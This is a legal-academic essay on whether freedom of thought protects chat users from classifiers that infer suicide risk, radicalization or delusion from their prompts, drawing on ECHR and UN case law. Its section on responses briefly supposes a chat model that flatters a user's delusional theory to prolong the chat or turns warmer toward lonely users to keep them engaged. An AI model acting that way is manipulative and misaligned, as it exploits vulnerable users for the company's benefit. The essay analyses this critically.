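Neither judgment fits ordinary inference from text very well, because nobody made A write the sentence about Friday. But *Alexandridis* fits what can happen after a false inference. Suppose a law required chat services to restrict anyone whom a classifier flagged as suicidal until the user gave a satisfactory explanation. A would have to tell the company about the house move, and perhaps about the divorce that led to it, to get the service back. C would have to describe an unpublished novel. In each case a presumption about the user's mind would force the user to reveal what was really in it, much as the presumption of Orthodoxy did in Athens.

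A service would also recreate the problem of the blank box if it let users opt out of monitoring but treated opting out as a sign of risk, because users would then disclose something about themselves by refusing.

One sentence in *Sinan Işık* may apply more broadly. The European Court of Human Rights wrote that state authorities may not "seek to discover" a person's religious beliefs or oblige the person to disclose them. Because these are alternatives, the ban on seeking to discover beliefs seems to apply even without compulsion. Police who ran a classifier over chat logs to find members of a sect would be seeking to discover beliefs, even if every user had typed freely. A government would answer that the Court was explaining a case about compulsory identity cards and had no reason to consider voluntary text. That answer is reasonable, and no judgment discussed here settles the point. The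 sentence also covers only religious beliefs, so it would help a user whose chats reveal a loss of faith more than it would help A.

The Strasbourg court has sometimes treated forced disclosure as something a state could justify. Four months after *Sinan Işık*, it decided a case about witnesses in Greek courts who likewise had to say that they were not Orthodox to avoid a religious oath. According to Law and Pluralism's case summary, *Dimitras e altri c. Grecia*, the judges accepted that the law pursued a legitimate aim, the proper administration of justice, but found a violation because the interference was disproportionate. Proportionality is the test for a qualified right. In *Alexandridis* the Greek government had also argued, as a fallback, that any forced disclosure was proportionate, and the Court found a violation without addressing that argument. The applicants won all three cases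 despite the difference in reasoning, but a proportionality test could put A at a serious disadvantage, because preventing suicide is a far stronger aim than keeping a religion box on an identity card.

### Punishment for a thought, real or inferred

The second attribute bears most directly on classifiers. According to Shaheed, states must never punish people for their thoughts alone, including beliefs, desires, fantasies and intentions they have not carried out. He adds that a state or a private body can violate this freedom "regardless of whether those thoughts were accurately identified or not".

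Accuracy therefore matters much less here than in a dispute over privacy or data protection. In the earlier illustration, fewer than 1% of flags for planned attacks were correct. Raising that figure to 99% would spare almost everyone whom the system had wrongly flagged. But if the company or the police penalised flagged users for what they were thinking, the more accurate system would violate the right to freedom of thought just as the less accurate one did. The 1% who were still wrongly flagged could also complain, since people can object to being punished for a thought without proving that they had it.

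The case closest to this is the UN Human Rights Committee's *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003). The committee usually avoids freedom of thought, and this case is the one possible exception. Kang handed out pamphlets against South Korea's military regime in the 1980s. The security agency arrested him in 1985 and, by his account, tortured him for 36 days until he confessed to spying for North Korea. A court sentenced him to life in prison. The prison authorities classified him as a communist, a label he rejected, under an "ideology conversion system" that offered better treatment to prisoners who changed their political opinions. Kang refused to convert and spent 13 years in solitary confinement.

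The committee held that the system was coercive. South Korea had by then replaced it with an oath to obey the law, but the committee found the same coercion in the oath. It objected to offering prisoners better conditions and a better chance of parole to alter what they thought. It held that this violated Articles 18(1) and 19(1), which protect thought and opinion, in conjunction with the ban on discrimination. Reserving ordinary advantages for prisoners who gave the right answer was enough to amount to coercion, even without beatings or threats.

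*Kang* is a weaker precedent for inferred thoughts than it first appears. The committee said that the state had isolated Kang apparently because of his "presumed political opinion", which suggests that the state's belief about his mind mattered more than what was in it. But it said this when applying Article 10, on the humane treatment of prisoners. Under Article 18, it remarked that South Korea had failed to show that the system was necessary for any of the permitted purposes, a test that would not apply if the right were strictly absolute.

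No source discussed here defines punishment, so the best guide is what General Comment No. 22 says about coercion. In it, the UN Human Rights Committee counts threats of force and criminal penalties as coercion, along with policies that have the same intention or effect, such as restricting people's access to education, medical care or employment because of what they believe. The same protection applies to people with non-religious beliefs. Losing something of practical value can therefore count as punishment, at least if a state takes it away.

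Shaheed applies the attribute to surveillance and predictive technology. He reports that many states monitor communications on the theory that they can identify "extremist thinking" and step in before anyone acts on it, and that some prosecute people for opening online material that might be useful to a terrorist. Such laws can catch someone like User B, who has read a manifesto for three weeks and planned nothing. Shaheed also cites research that people change what they write when they know someone is watching. Some of those he consulted believe that surveillance eventually changes what people read and think as well.

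He points out that predictive "mind-reading" systems infer thoughts from a psychological profile built from large amounts of data, rather than revealing actual thoughts. Someone may then punish a person for the inferred thoughts, whether or not the system has invaded the person's mental privacy. His examples include lie detectors that analyse heart rate and facial features, emotion detection that Chinese authorities reportedly use to look for criminal states of mind, and employers who might one day penalise workers for thoughts about joining a union. He also cites a 2018 study in which emotion recognition software judged black faces to be angry twice as often as white ones, so false inferences may affect some racial groups more than others.

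Most of those systems use the face or the body. Two others are closer to chat because they used ordinary digital records. Facebook reportedly claimed that its marketing tools could tell when children felt "insecure" or "worthless", and lending apps in Kenya allegedly mined phone data to predict when users were most vulnerable to predatory credit offers. The danger was that the companies would exploit the states they inferred, rather than punish people for them, so these cases fall under the next attribute. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, Shaheed described technology's ability to infer thoughts as relatively inconsistent and inaccurate.

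### Changing what someone thinks

A right against any influence on thought would be absurd, because people influence one another's thoughts all the time. Shaheed describes three ways of altering thought that scholars consider impermissible. Coercion uses force, threats or, as in *Kang*, pressure through benefits. Modification changes the brain directly, for example with drugs or electrical stimulation, which a chat model cannot do. Manipulation works by controlling a person's psychological processes. The drafters of the ICCPR expressly excluded "moral or intellectual persuasion" from coercion, but gave no test for when persuasion becomes manipulation.

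The European Court of Human Rights had an opportunity to discuss forced changes of belief in *Case of Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999). A judge had released a group of suspected sect members into their families' care. On police orders, they were then taken to a hotel and shut in their rooms, each with a guard, while members of an anti-sect group "deprogrammed" them, according to the Court's case note (1999). After nine days the authorities questioned them. The Court unanimously found an unlawful deprivation of liberty. It then held that it did not need to examine the complaint about freedom of thought separately, according to the record on Lexploria, a legal research site.

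The deprogramming was an unusually clear attempt to change beliefs by force, but the Court decided the case on the ground that people had been locked in a hotel. Courts often stop once they have found one violation, so the judgment is not evidence that deprogramming is lawful. But a lawyer for C, who has not been detained, cannot learn from it how far someone may go in trying to change another person's mind.

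To fill the gap, Shaheed proposes four factors. They are his suggestions and do not bind any court.

- Consent: did the person agree, explicitly or tacitly, and was the agreement free, informed and within their capacity to give?
- Concealment: would a reasonable person have noticed the intended influence? For online content, did the service clearly tell users when and why it removed or displayed something?
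- Unequal power: did the more powerful side use its position to promote one narrative and exclude others, and could the person easily change or appeal the result?
- Harm: did the influence cause harm, or did someone intend it to?

The weight of each factor varies with the case, and the factors do not add up to a score. For instance, imbalances of power may matter most when a company filters what children see, while harm may matter most between parent and child. Scholars disagree about whether manipulation requires harm or is only made worse by it. Shaheed also warns that influence which undermines rational decision-making may impair freedom of thought even if nearly everyone shares its goal. This applies to suicide prevention, where a company could not defend a deceptive technique simply by showing that it kept A alive.

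Consent raises a problem specific to systems that look for mental instability. If a company correctly infers that C is losing touch with reality, C may not have the capacity to consent to what it does next. If the inference is wrong, C can consent, but the response is designed for a condition C doesn't have. One person Shaheed consulted, however, argued that treatment can restore freedom of thought to a person with delusions. Shaheed also records reports that some doctors have used forced medication and shock treatment to alter thoughts or to punish inferred ones. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts forced treatment only as a last resort, for the shortest appropriate time and with adequate safeguards. A chat model that independently treats C's beliefs as symptoms offers none of those safeguards, although it also has far less power over C than a hospital does.

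### The conditions for thinking freely

Shaheed's fourth attribute is a possible duty of states to create an environment in which people can think freely, though Shaheed admits it is uncertain what this would require. Access to information is the most concrete part, because a person who lacks information has less to think with. A former Strasbourg judge argues that ill-informed people cannot think freely at all.

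The attribute can support opposite policies on inference from text. If users censor themselves because they know that a classifier analyzes what they write, a state could protect free thought by limiting the classifier. If a model keeps agreeing with C about the coded messages, the state could protect C's ability to reason by requiring the company to detect the problem and intervene. Some of Shaheed's informants distrust the whole idea and warn that governments could use a duty to provide the right conditions for thought as an excuse for propaganda and re-education. Because the attribute could justify monitoring as easily as forbid it, it is unlikely to decide a case by itself. It is more useful as a reason to interpret the duties in other treaties generously.

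### Testing what a chat service does with its inference

A chat service can respond in several ways to what it infers about a user. The table applies Shaheed's four factors to the responses that might influence what the user thinks.

| Response | Consent | Concealment | Unequal power | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | General terms of service at most | None, since the user sees it | Small, since the user can ignore it | Brief annoyance if the inference is wrong |
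| Change of tone | General terms of service at most | The user sees the words but not the reason for them | Moderate, since the company shapes every reply | Depends on what the new tone is for |
| Unannounced switch to another model | None to the particular switch | High | High, since the user cannot contest a switch they do not know about | Often none, and the answers may be better |
| Arguing against a belief | Real if the user asked for an opinion | Low if the model states its reasons | High if the model draws on what it has inferred about the user | Depends on the belief and the methods |

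Showing A a crisis line clearly does not violate the absolute protection of thought. A can close the message and keep writing to the landlord, and loses nothing that could count as punishment. The inference may be wrong and the message may be irritating, but freedom of thought does not protect people from being told that help is available.

A softer tone is also ordinary social behaviour, since people lower their voices around someone who seems upset. It is closer to manipulation if the company has a purpose the user would not expect. Suppose a model infers that A is lonely and becomes warmer because lonely users then stay longer. A does not know about the inference or its commercial use, and the company has exploited a vulnerable moment, as the Kenyan lenders allegedly did. If the warmth is meant only to avoid hurting A, the same words raise little concern. An outsider could not tell the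 two cases apart by reading the chat, so a court would need evidence of how the company trained the model and which responses it rewarded.

Switching models without telling the user is concealment, but it is manipulation only if it is also meant to affect what the user thinks. If the second model is merely slower and more careful, A is getting a different service without being told, which may be a problem under consumer or data protection law but hardly affects freedom of thought. But if the company has instructed the second model to steer people away from certain ideas, B would believe that the same assistant had changed its view, when the company had replaced that assistant because of what it inferred about B's opinions. A short notice, with a reason and a way to object, would remove most of the problem.

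Arguing a user out of a belief is often the most defensible response, even though it sounds like the gravest intrusion. C asked whether the model was sending coded messages. A model that says no and explains why is using persuasion, which the ICCPR's drafters chose not to prohibit, and C remains free to disbelieve it. As one group told Shaheed, the freedom does not protect people from the thoughts of others. The argument becomes manipulation when the model relies on something other than its reasons, such as invented evidence, a claim to be worried about C, or points timed for the hours when it has inferred that C is tired. Flattering C's theory to prolong the chat is open to the same objection, so avoiding disagreement is not safe for a company either.

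The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child has urged states to outlaw digital practices that manipulate children's thinking or intrude on their freedom of thought, and it mentions automated systems that can affect how children behave or feel. The committee presumably did not mean to include a model that cheers up a sad 14-year-old, although a literal reading would. Still, a company whose model adjusts its replies to a teenager's inferred mood should expect closer scrutiny than if the user were an adult. The EU AI Act has its own bans on manipulation, with different conditions.

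Refusing and banning are more likely to be punishment. With a refusal, it helps to ask whether the company would refuse the same request from anyone. If B asks how to build a bomb, the model declines because of the request, and would give a chemistry teacher the same answer. If the model stops helping B with statistics homework because a classifier has labelled B as radicalized, B loses help because of an inferred opinion. Most refusals will fall between these two. A model may answer a pharmacist's question about lethal doses but refuse the same question from A, because A's earlier message suggests that the answer would probably contribute to self-harm. The company could fairly say that it wants to prevent a foreseeable injury, not penalise despair. Intention matters for that defence, and the company can support it by refusing only information that A could use for self-harm.

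A ban removes all of B's access at once, including to any saved work, so it is harder to present as a precaution. Whether it penalises thought depends on the company's reason for it. If the company bans B for threatening a named person, it is responding to an act, and the threat belongs to the forum externum even if B did not mean it. But if it bans B because three weeks of approving questions raised a risk score, it is penalising B for an opinion and for a prediction about where that opinion will lead. The company's records may contain both reasons, and B will usually see only a notice about the company's usage policies.

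The ban on B may also be too mild to count as punishment. Kang spent 13 years in solitary confinement, whereas B can open an account with a competitor the same day. Shaheed does not say that a punishment must reach a minimum severity, but a court would probably look for one, as courts do in cases about inhuman treatment. B's claim would be stronger if the university had made the chat model part of its courses, because the ban would then restrict access to education, something General Comment No. 22 specifically mentions.

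Suppose a ministry paid a company to offer banned users such as B their accounts back if they completed a series of chats designed to moderate their views. Nobody would force B to take part, but the state would be offering a benefit in exchange for a change of political opinion, which the committee condemned in South Korea's prisons in *Kang*. Governments run deradicalization programmes, and Shaheed notes that research does not clearly show whether they change anyone's thoughts. He considers them lawful only if they do not amount to coercion. B's lawyers would argue that an inducement can be coercive outside prison too, and the ministry would reply that Kang could not walk away from the offer.

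### Whom the right binds

The actor so far has usually been a company, but the ICCPR binds only states. Shaheed notes that states must respect a right in their own conduct, protect people from violations by others and take positive steps to fulfil it.

The right is absolute mainly in the state's duty to respect it. A state must never punish B for an opinion. To protect B from a company, however, it need only take reasonable measures, and in choosing them it may consider the rights of the company and of B's possible victims. The law therefore allows much of the balancing when a company acts by itself that it excludes when the police act. ODIHR calls on states to monitor large technology companies and hold them accountable. It points out that private firms develop most AI for profit and largely outside democratic oversight, and that existing rules do not adequately address their influence.

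Companies also have responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles assign states a duty to protect human rights and companies a responsibility to respect them, and ask both to provide remedies. They are not a treaty, and B cannot sue under them. Drawing on the principles, Shaheed recommends that technology companies examine how their products might violate freedom of thought, including in the hands of third parties, and pay particular attention to children and other vulnerable people. Companies that find a problem should, he says, adopt an alternative that complies better with human rights law. He also asks them to report regularly on the difficulties they meet and to make independent research possible. A company that followed this advice would assess its distress classifier both for false alarms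 and for what a police force, an employer or an abusive partner could do with the results.

The absolute ban applies in full when a company's act counts as the state's. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual tests in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A private party's conduct is attributable to the state if the law empowers that party to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. In *Riera Blume*, an anti-sect group carried out the deprogramming after the police had ordered the transfer to the hotel, and the European Court of Human Rights still held Spain responsible for the detention.

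A company that scans chats and bans B on its own initiative is acting privately. If it keeps B talking and draws out B's views at the request of the police, it is probably acting on their instructions. A company that voluntarily sends B's messages to the police is still acting privately, but whatever the police then do is state conduct.

Laws that require scanning are easier to challenge than these tests might suggest. Parliament's decision to impose the scan is itself an act of the state, so A would not have to prove that the company had become an arm of the state. The more scanning a government requires by law, the more directly that scanning can be challenged under a right the government cannot limit. Users have a weaker claim if the government leaves the scan to companies' discretion, even though the classifier reads the same messages.

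### Whether the right is developed enough to decide a case

Many lawyers doubt that freedom of thought can decide anything. One scholar told Shaheed that it was "the only human right without any real application". *The right to freedom of thought* (O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) gives two likely reasons for the neglect. Some people regard the right as symbolic because nobody can observe a thought, which makes violations hard to detect. Others think that privacy, free expression and the ban on torture already protect everything that matters. The cases give this second view some support. *Riera Blume* was decided on the right to liberty, and *Kang*'s years in isolation came under the article on prisoners.

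O'Callaghan and colleagues answer the first doubt by pointing to newer scholarship on data collection (including by mental health websites), brain research and the manipulation of political choices. Inference weakens the old assumption, because someone who claims to know what A is thinking has identified the thought that A can complain about. They answer the second doubt by saying that privacy and expression are only qualified rights, so a government could still defeat A's claim under them by citing suicide prevention. Freedom of thought is absolute and allows no such defence, so it does not overlap completely with those rights.

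Shaheed reports that Spain's Constitutional Court found that political microtargeting, the use of personal data to tailor what voters see, threatens "ideological freedom", which scholars interpret as a mixture of freedom of thought and opinion. The case concerned profiles built from data and involved no confinement or oath. The court applied Spain's constitution, so courts elsewhere need not follow it, but more than 100 national constitutions recognise freedom of thought and could support similar arguments.

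A more serious worry is that the right could forbid too much. O'Callaghan and colleagues observe that if certain speech violates another person's freedom of thought, the absolute right must always prevail, and people may become afraid to speak. If a court held that a chat model's arguing against C's belief was impermissible alteration, no benefit to C could justify it, and companies would train their models to agree or to say nothing. Judges who foresee this have a strong incentive to interpret manipulation narrowly. Because the right has no exceptions, they will hesitate to apply it to anything they might later want to excuse.

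How far A, B or C could rely on the right therefore depends on the claim. Case law supports a complaint that the state forced a user to disclose a religious belief or used benefits to change a political one. The UN materials give good support to a complaint about punishment for an inferred opinion, but no judgment directly addresses the point. A complaint about manipulation by a chat model rests on factors proposed by a rapporteur, which no court in the cases discussed here has applied. None of those cases concerned a person who had typed the evidence voluntarily.

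## Whether a prompt counts as thought or as expression

A government defending a scan of chats would probably first point out that User A typed the sentence about Friday and sent it to a company's server. If that makes the sentence expression, A has only qualified rights against the scan, and a court can weigh them against the prevention of suicide. The two main replies are that some exchanges with a machine are part of thinking, and that even if A's words are expression, the state of mind someone infers from them still belongs to the forum internum.

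### The case for expression

The wording of the treaties favours the government. O'Callaghan and colleagues read both the ICCPR and the European Convention as giving absolute protection only to "unmanifested" thought. In *The Right to Mental Privacy*, Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025) likewise place thoughts put into words under freedom of expression, a very broad but qualified right. A prompt seems clearly to count as expression, because the user picks the words, can delete them before sending and expects an answer.

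User rights groups classify prompts in much the same way. FIRE, a US free speech organisation, compares writing a prompt to typing a search query or posting on social media, and argues that the First Amendment protects it. EFF, a digital rights group, treats prompts as private communications, which the US government can obtain only with probable cause and a specific warrant. Either approach would give A real protection, but under EFF's a judge could still authorise the government to read A's prompts, which an absolute right would not allow.

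Courts have taken a similar approach to writing far more private than a prompt. In *R. v. Anderson* (2002), prosecutors wanted to use a defendant's journals at his third trial. The trial judge excluded them, partly because the defendant would probably have had to testify to explain them, and the case ended in an acquittal. The Ontario Court of Appeal allowed the prosecution's appeal, observing that the defendant had written the journals before the state was involved. A chat user who types to a model at home is in the same position. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Wanner v. Germany* (2018). As Ligthart and colleagues point out, it examined a witness's duty to disclose memories of a crime under the qualified right to freedom of expression, although the witness had not yet put those memories into words.

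### The case for thought

Many philosophers and psychologists doubt this account's assumption that people think first and express themselves afterwards. *The Autonomous Mind* (McCarthy-Jones, 2019) bases a legal argument on the theory of extended cognition, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. They argued that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head also counts as thinking when it happens outside the head. On this theory, someone who does a sum on paper or rearranges Scrabble tiles to find a word is thinking with the paper or the tiles, and a notebook may serve as memory for a person with dementia.

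Clark and Chalmers set three conditions for treating an outside resource as part of someone's mind. The person must rely on it constantly and rarely act without consulting it, have easy access to its information, and accept that information automatically. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably not meet these conditions. McCarthy-Jones replies that people now carry search engines in their pockets and trust what they find, so searches have become thought. He concludes that the law should protect searches and diaries absolutely.

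Chat models easily meet the second condition, and some users may meet the first. The third is harder to meet because a sensible user checks the model's answers. C, who accepts every hint the model gives about coded messages, comes closer to meeting it than a sceptical user. If the law relied on these conditions, it could give more protection to the chats of people who trust the model too much, which would be odd.

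A better argument for treating chats as thought comes from psychology. O'Callaghan and colleagues cite the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that thinking begins as conversation between a child and an adult and only later becomes silent inner speech. On this view, some speech creates a thought as it is spoken. C may not know what C believes about the messages until C has typed the question and seen it on the screen. McCarthy-Jones applies the idea to AI in *The state can read your mind*. He notes that the UK's technology secretary had to hand over his ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and argues that the state should not be able to read typing that is "genuinely exploratory and unfinished". Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, more bluntly calls prompts conversations with ourselves.

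Limiting protection to exploratory writing is sensible because it would exclude a finished threat or A's letter to the landlord. But a judge or an official would have to read B's three weeks of questions to find out whether they were exploratory, and by then the protection would have failed.

The Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), a case about possessing child pornography, partly supports treating a prompt as thought. The judges remarked that people speak of "thinking aloud" because thoughts often take shape only when someone expresses them. They upheld the offence but made an exception for material that a person creates alone and keeps strictly for personal use. They based the exception on freedom of expression, weighing the harm to children against the intrusion on private writing, so under *Sharpe* thinking aloud gets extra weight in the balancing but is not exempt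 from it. A chat would also fit the exception badly, because the model writes half of it and the company keeps a copy.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not forbid a man to possess an obscene film privately, because that would mean claiming a right to "control the moral content of a person's thoughts". In 2002 the Court rejected the argument that Congress could ban simulated child pornography because it encouraged paedophiles to offend. These rulings would help B if a state tried to punish B merely for reading the manifesto. They do not settle whether a company may examine what B typed about it, since *Stanley* concerned the government's power to control what people watch and think.

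The UN's experts have come close to the second position without adopting it. According to Shaheed, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression suggested in a 2021 report that online searches and the viewing of content are expressions of private "thought". Both sides can use that phrase, because it describes the searches as expression and their content as thought. The present rapporteur, Irene Khan, returned to digital technology in a June 2026 report. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’* summarises the report and mentions chatbots because they can form manipulative relationships with children. That concern is about how a model affects its users, and it doesn't settle whether their prompts are thought or expression.

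Shaheed reported the case for extended cognition, citing submissions from Alegre, the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz and ODIHR, among others, but he was wary of it. He warned that absolute protection for some forms of expression would cause complications, including in the justice system. If B's chats were thought, police investigating a bombing could never obtain them, however strong their evidence against B. He also warned that such protection could alter the conditional nature of freedom of expression. The American Convention on Human Rights illustrates another risk of merging the two rights. Its Article 13 protects "freedom of thought and expression" together, and apparently does not protect thought absolutely. A lawyer who persuades a court that thought and expression are inseparable may therefore end up with less protection for thought.

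Extended cognition also creates a problem for AI safety. O'Callaghan and colleagues describe the philosopher J. Adam Carter's argument that if a person's thoughts partly consist of something outside the head, tampering with that thing indirectly manipulates the thoughts. Suppose a company discovers that its model has been agreeing with C about the coded messages, and retrains the model to disagree. If the model is part of C's thinking, the company has altered C's thoughts. An absolute right might then forbid the correction, even though the company was repairing a fault in its own product.

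A chat is also less private than a notebook in a drawer. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, describes people confiding acute distress to systems that feel private but offer nothing like professional secrecy. This is a good reason for stronger confidentiality, which a legislature could provide without declaring prompts to be thoughts. An opinion piece from *The New York Times*, reprinted as DT Next's *Chatbot confessions*, proposes an "AI interaction privilege" modelled on the one between psychotherapist and patient. It would cover a man's confession to a chatbot about burning a Bible because he described neither a planned crime nor an imminent threat. That test would protect most of what B typed and still allow an exception in an emergency.

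### The case for protecting the inference

The third position avoids most of these difficulties because it does not apply to the prompt itself. A wrote about a letter and about Friday, not about wanting to die, so a system that infers A wants to die has gone beyond what A expressed. Ligthart and colleagues quote Bublitz's main condition for protection under freedom of thought: the revelation of "unexpressed thoughts", meaning thoughts that the person has not manifested through voluntary actions such as speech. Bublitz has brain imaging in mind, but his condition fits any despair A feels better than it fits the sentence A wrote.

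The third position also has some support in law. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* counts the freedom not to express an opinion as part of the absolute right to hold one. *What is Thought, or what Should it Be?* (Ligthart, 2025) notes that the Strasbourg court has described the intention to vote for a particular party as a thought confined to the forum internum. If a model inferred how B intends to vote from questions about tax and immigration, it would have inferred something the Court places in the forum internum, even though B typed every question freely.

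A US case shows how hard it is to separate thought from conduct. A man with convictions for sex offences, whom the courts called Doe, drove to a park in Lafayette, Indiana, watched children, had sexual thoughts about them and left. An anonymous source, possibly from his support group, told officials about the thoughts, and the city banned him from all its parks. McCarthy-Jones recounts that a panel of three appeal judges overturned the ban in 2003 because it punished "pure thought". The panel treated Doe's thoughts as protected even though someone had reported them. The full court restored the ban a year later, reasoning that the city had responded to what Doe did. A company that bans B could similarly point to the messages as an act.

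The third position is weakest on control. Bublitz argues that brain imaging bypasses the person, whereas A chose every word. Ligthart and colleagues doubt that even brain scans regularly bypass a person's control completely, because the subject usually has to perform a task or look at something. They also read *Alexandridis* and *Sinan Işık* as cases about the qualified freedom to manifest a religion, since the applicants would have revealed their beliefs by their own deliberate acts. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Court's statement in *Sinan Işık* that the right not to disclose one's religion belongs to the inner realm. If it is right, though, the same reasoning would seem to apply to A's prompt, because typing is also a deliberate act.

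A could answer that choosing words is different from choosing what they reveal. Someone who tells a friend about a sleepless night knows roughly what the friend will infer, but a chat model's user does not know which details raise a risk score, or that a question about removal vans could lower it. The less a user can foresee the inference, the closer the method comes to bypassing the user's control. By this measure, a system that combines small signs over months is more suspect than one that responds to an explicit plea for help.

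The freedom not to reveal one's thoughts can protect only users who had the thoughts a system attributes to them. Users whom the system flags by mistake would have to rely on the ban on punishing inferred thoughts, or on data protection law, which covers false inferences as well as true ones.

### Why an inference by a company differs from one by a friend

If inferring an unexpressed thought violates an absolute right, people seem to violate that right in ordinary life. A woman who notices that her brother is low has inferred his state of mind without asking. Ryberg (2017), in *Neuroscience, Mind Reading, and Mental Privacy*, argues that it is difficult to say what would violate a right to mental privacy without including natural mind reading, which people generally see nothing wrong with.

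McCarthy-Jones offers an evolutionary answer. Children start to work out what others are thinking at about age four, but people also evolved to hide their thoughts and are good at it. Adults detect children's lies only slightly more often than chance. He argues that technology that overwhelms these defences gives its owner an unnatural power over everyone else. This argument is persuasive for a working brain scanner but less so for chat, because no published evidence shows that a classifier infers A's state from text more accurately than A's sister could. Superior ability is therefore not yet the main difference between the classifier and the sister.

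Scale is a clearer difference. If A's sister misjudges A, she makes one mistake, but a classifier that runs across a whole chat service can misjudge millions of people. A company can also keep its conclusion in a file that A cannot see, whereas the sister's impression fades and she can correct it in conversation. Loeb & Loeb considers it inevitable that someone will subpoena or sell the records of thought that AI companies now hold.

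People may behave differently when they know such records exist. McCarthy-Jones cites Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's study of internet searches before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed mass surveillance. Searches for terms that might get a person into trouble with the government fell by 10%. This is good evidence that people search differently when they think someone is watching, but it is evidence that they think differently only if searching is a form of thinking, or if people who stop looking things up also stop wondering about them.

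The company also has more power over B than the sister does. In *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the Strasbourg court accepted the conviction of military officers who had tried to convert soldiers under their command, because rank made it hard for the soldiers to resist. McCarthy-Jones suggests that those who own mind-reading technology have a similar advantage over the people they study. The officers were trying to change beliefs, so the case supports him only by analogy. But while the sister can at most voice her worry or make a phone call, a company can close B's account or give B's name to the police, and B can do little in return.

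These replies explain why the law should treat companies more strictly than relatives, as the GDPR already does by exempting purely personal activity. The replies give less support to an absolute ban, because scale, records and power are matters of degree that courts can weigh in privacy cases. A school counsellor also keeps files and can call the police, yet few people think she violates an absolute right whenever she guesses that a pupil is unhappy.

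### Whether distress is a thought

The third position also requires that what the system infers be a thought. B's opinions count as thoughts on almost any definition, but distress is harder to classify because it is an emotion.

Nita Farahany's distinction between thoughts and emotions would put A's sadness outside the right, while her critics would include it. Neuroscientists disagree about the distinction. According to Shaheed, some have drawn it by the part of the brain mainly involved, while others consider the parts too interconnected to divide this way. Excluding emotions because nobody chooses them would exclude many thoughts too if, as another view Shaheed records holds, people often cannot stop a conscious thought once it has begun.

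Lawyers have a similar dispute over what Article 18 means. Ligthart defends a "moderate" view, on which the right mainly covers thoughts that have a major effect on how a person lives. He relies on the drafters, who added "thought" to protect political, scientific and philosophical views. He also relies on the Strasbourg court's repeated statement that Article 9 covers only views with a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance", which would exclude a choice of socks. Bublitz defends a "robust" view that covers mental states generally. He objects that the Court developed its test in cases about outward conduct, where it had reason to be strict because a person who wins may gain an exemption from the general law. Protecting an unexpressed thought creates no such exemption. Ligthart replies that Article 9 protects the manifestation of religion and belief but not of thought,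 so the Court can only mean inner thought when it applies its test to freedom of thought.

Ligthart is more convincing than Bublitz on what the Strasbourg court has said, though he concedes that the court has never applied the test to a case about inner thought. Bublitz's view fits the UN treaty better, because the UN committee extends freedom of thought to "all matters". The older Strasbourg cases are inconsistent. In *Salonen v. Finland*, the European Commission of Human Rights, which used to screen cases for the court, accepted that parents' wish to give their daughter a certain forename was a "thought", which even Bublitz finds too broad.

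The dispute may matter less for A than it seems. A system that flags suicide risk goes beyond detecting sadness and infers that A may intend to die, and perhaps that A has judged life not worth living. If an intention to vote is a thought, an intention to die seems to be one too. Farahany's distinction would matter more for a model that only detects that A is lonely or irritable.

The Strasbourg test creates more trouble for C. A belief in coded messages may be serious and important to C, and even internally consistent, but a judge might not call it cogent. C would then lose the protection of freedom of thought because of the disordered thinking that the system was looking for. Others with disordered thinking, who are most affected by a search for mental instability, could lose protection in the same way.

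### When an intrusion is serious enough

Despite their disagreement, Ligthart and Bublitz both think an absolute right has to be narrow, and that judges could keep it narrow by asking how serious the interference was. Ligthart and van de Pol (2025), in *Freedom of Thought: Absolute Protection of Mental Privacy and Mental Integrity?*, propose three general factors for deciding when the absolute right applies and when qualified protection is enough: the mental effects of an interference and the method that produced them, the vulnerability of the victim, and the context. ODIHR based its own criteria on their work. It gives politics, religion and sexual orientation as examples of content people have a strong interest in keeping private, and counts children, the elderly, people with mental disabilities and people in custody as particularly vulnerable.

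Ligthart and colleagues base their approach on Article 3 of the European Convention, under which judges decided in *Gäfgen* whether threats were severe enough to count as inhuman treatment. Under Article 3 the court may consider the purpose of the treatment, but they leave purpose out because considering it would bring proportionality back into an absolute right.

The scholars devised these criteria for brain technology in criminal justice, and no court has adopted them. The table applies them to inference from chat.

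| Criterion | A, flagged for suicide risk | B, flagged for radicalization | C, flagged for losing touch with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of effect | Slight, unless A stops confiding in anyone | B may stop reading and asking about politics | C may feel watched, which could feed the belief |
| Kind of content | Emotion and possible intention, so disputed | Political opinion, with a strong claim to protection | A belief, though perhaps not a cogent one |
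| Method and control | A stated no feeling, so had little control over the inference | B stated the opinion and controlled that disclosure | C disclosed the belief, but not any doubt about C's own mind |
| Vulnerability | High if the inference is right | Usually ordinary, but higher for a minor | High if the inference is right, ordinary if C is a novelist |
| Context | Mild for a crisis line | Grave for a police file | Mild for a gentler reply, grave in a court hearing |

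B has the strongest claim under the content criterion, while A's is doubtful. Under the control criterion, A's claim is stronger than B's, because B said openly what B thought and A did not. A candid user leaves less to infer, and so has a weaker claim that a system extracted something unexpressed. B would do better to rely on the separate rule against punishing opinions, which applies whether B disclosed the opinion or a classifier predicted it.

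Assessing vulnerability is circular here. A and C count as vulnerable mainly if the system's inferences about them were right, so a judge would have to decide whether C is unwell before deciding whether anyone was allowed to find out. Age is easier to use, because a 14-year-old is vulnerable whatever the classifier's output.

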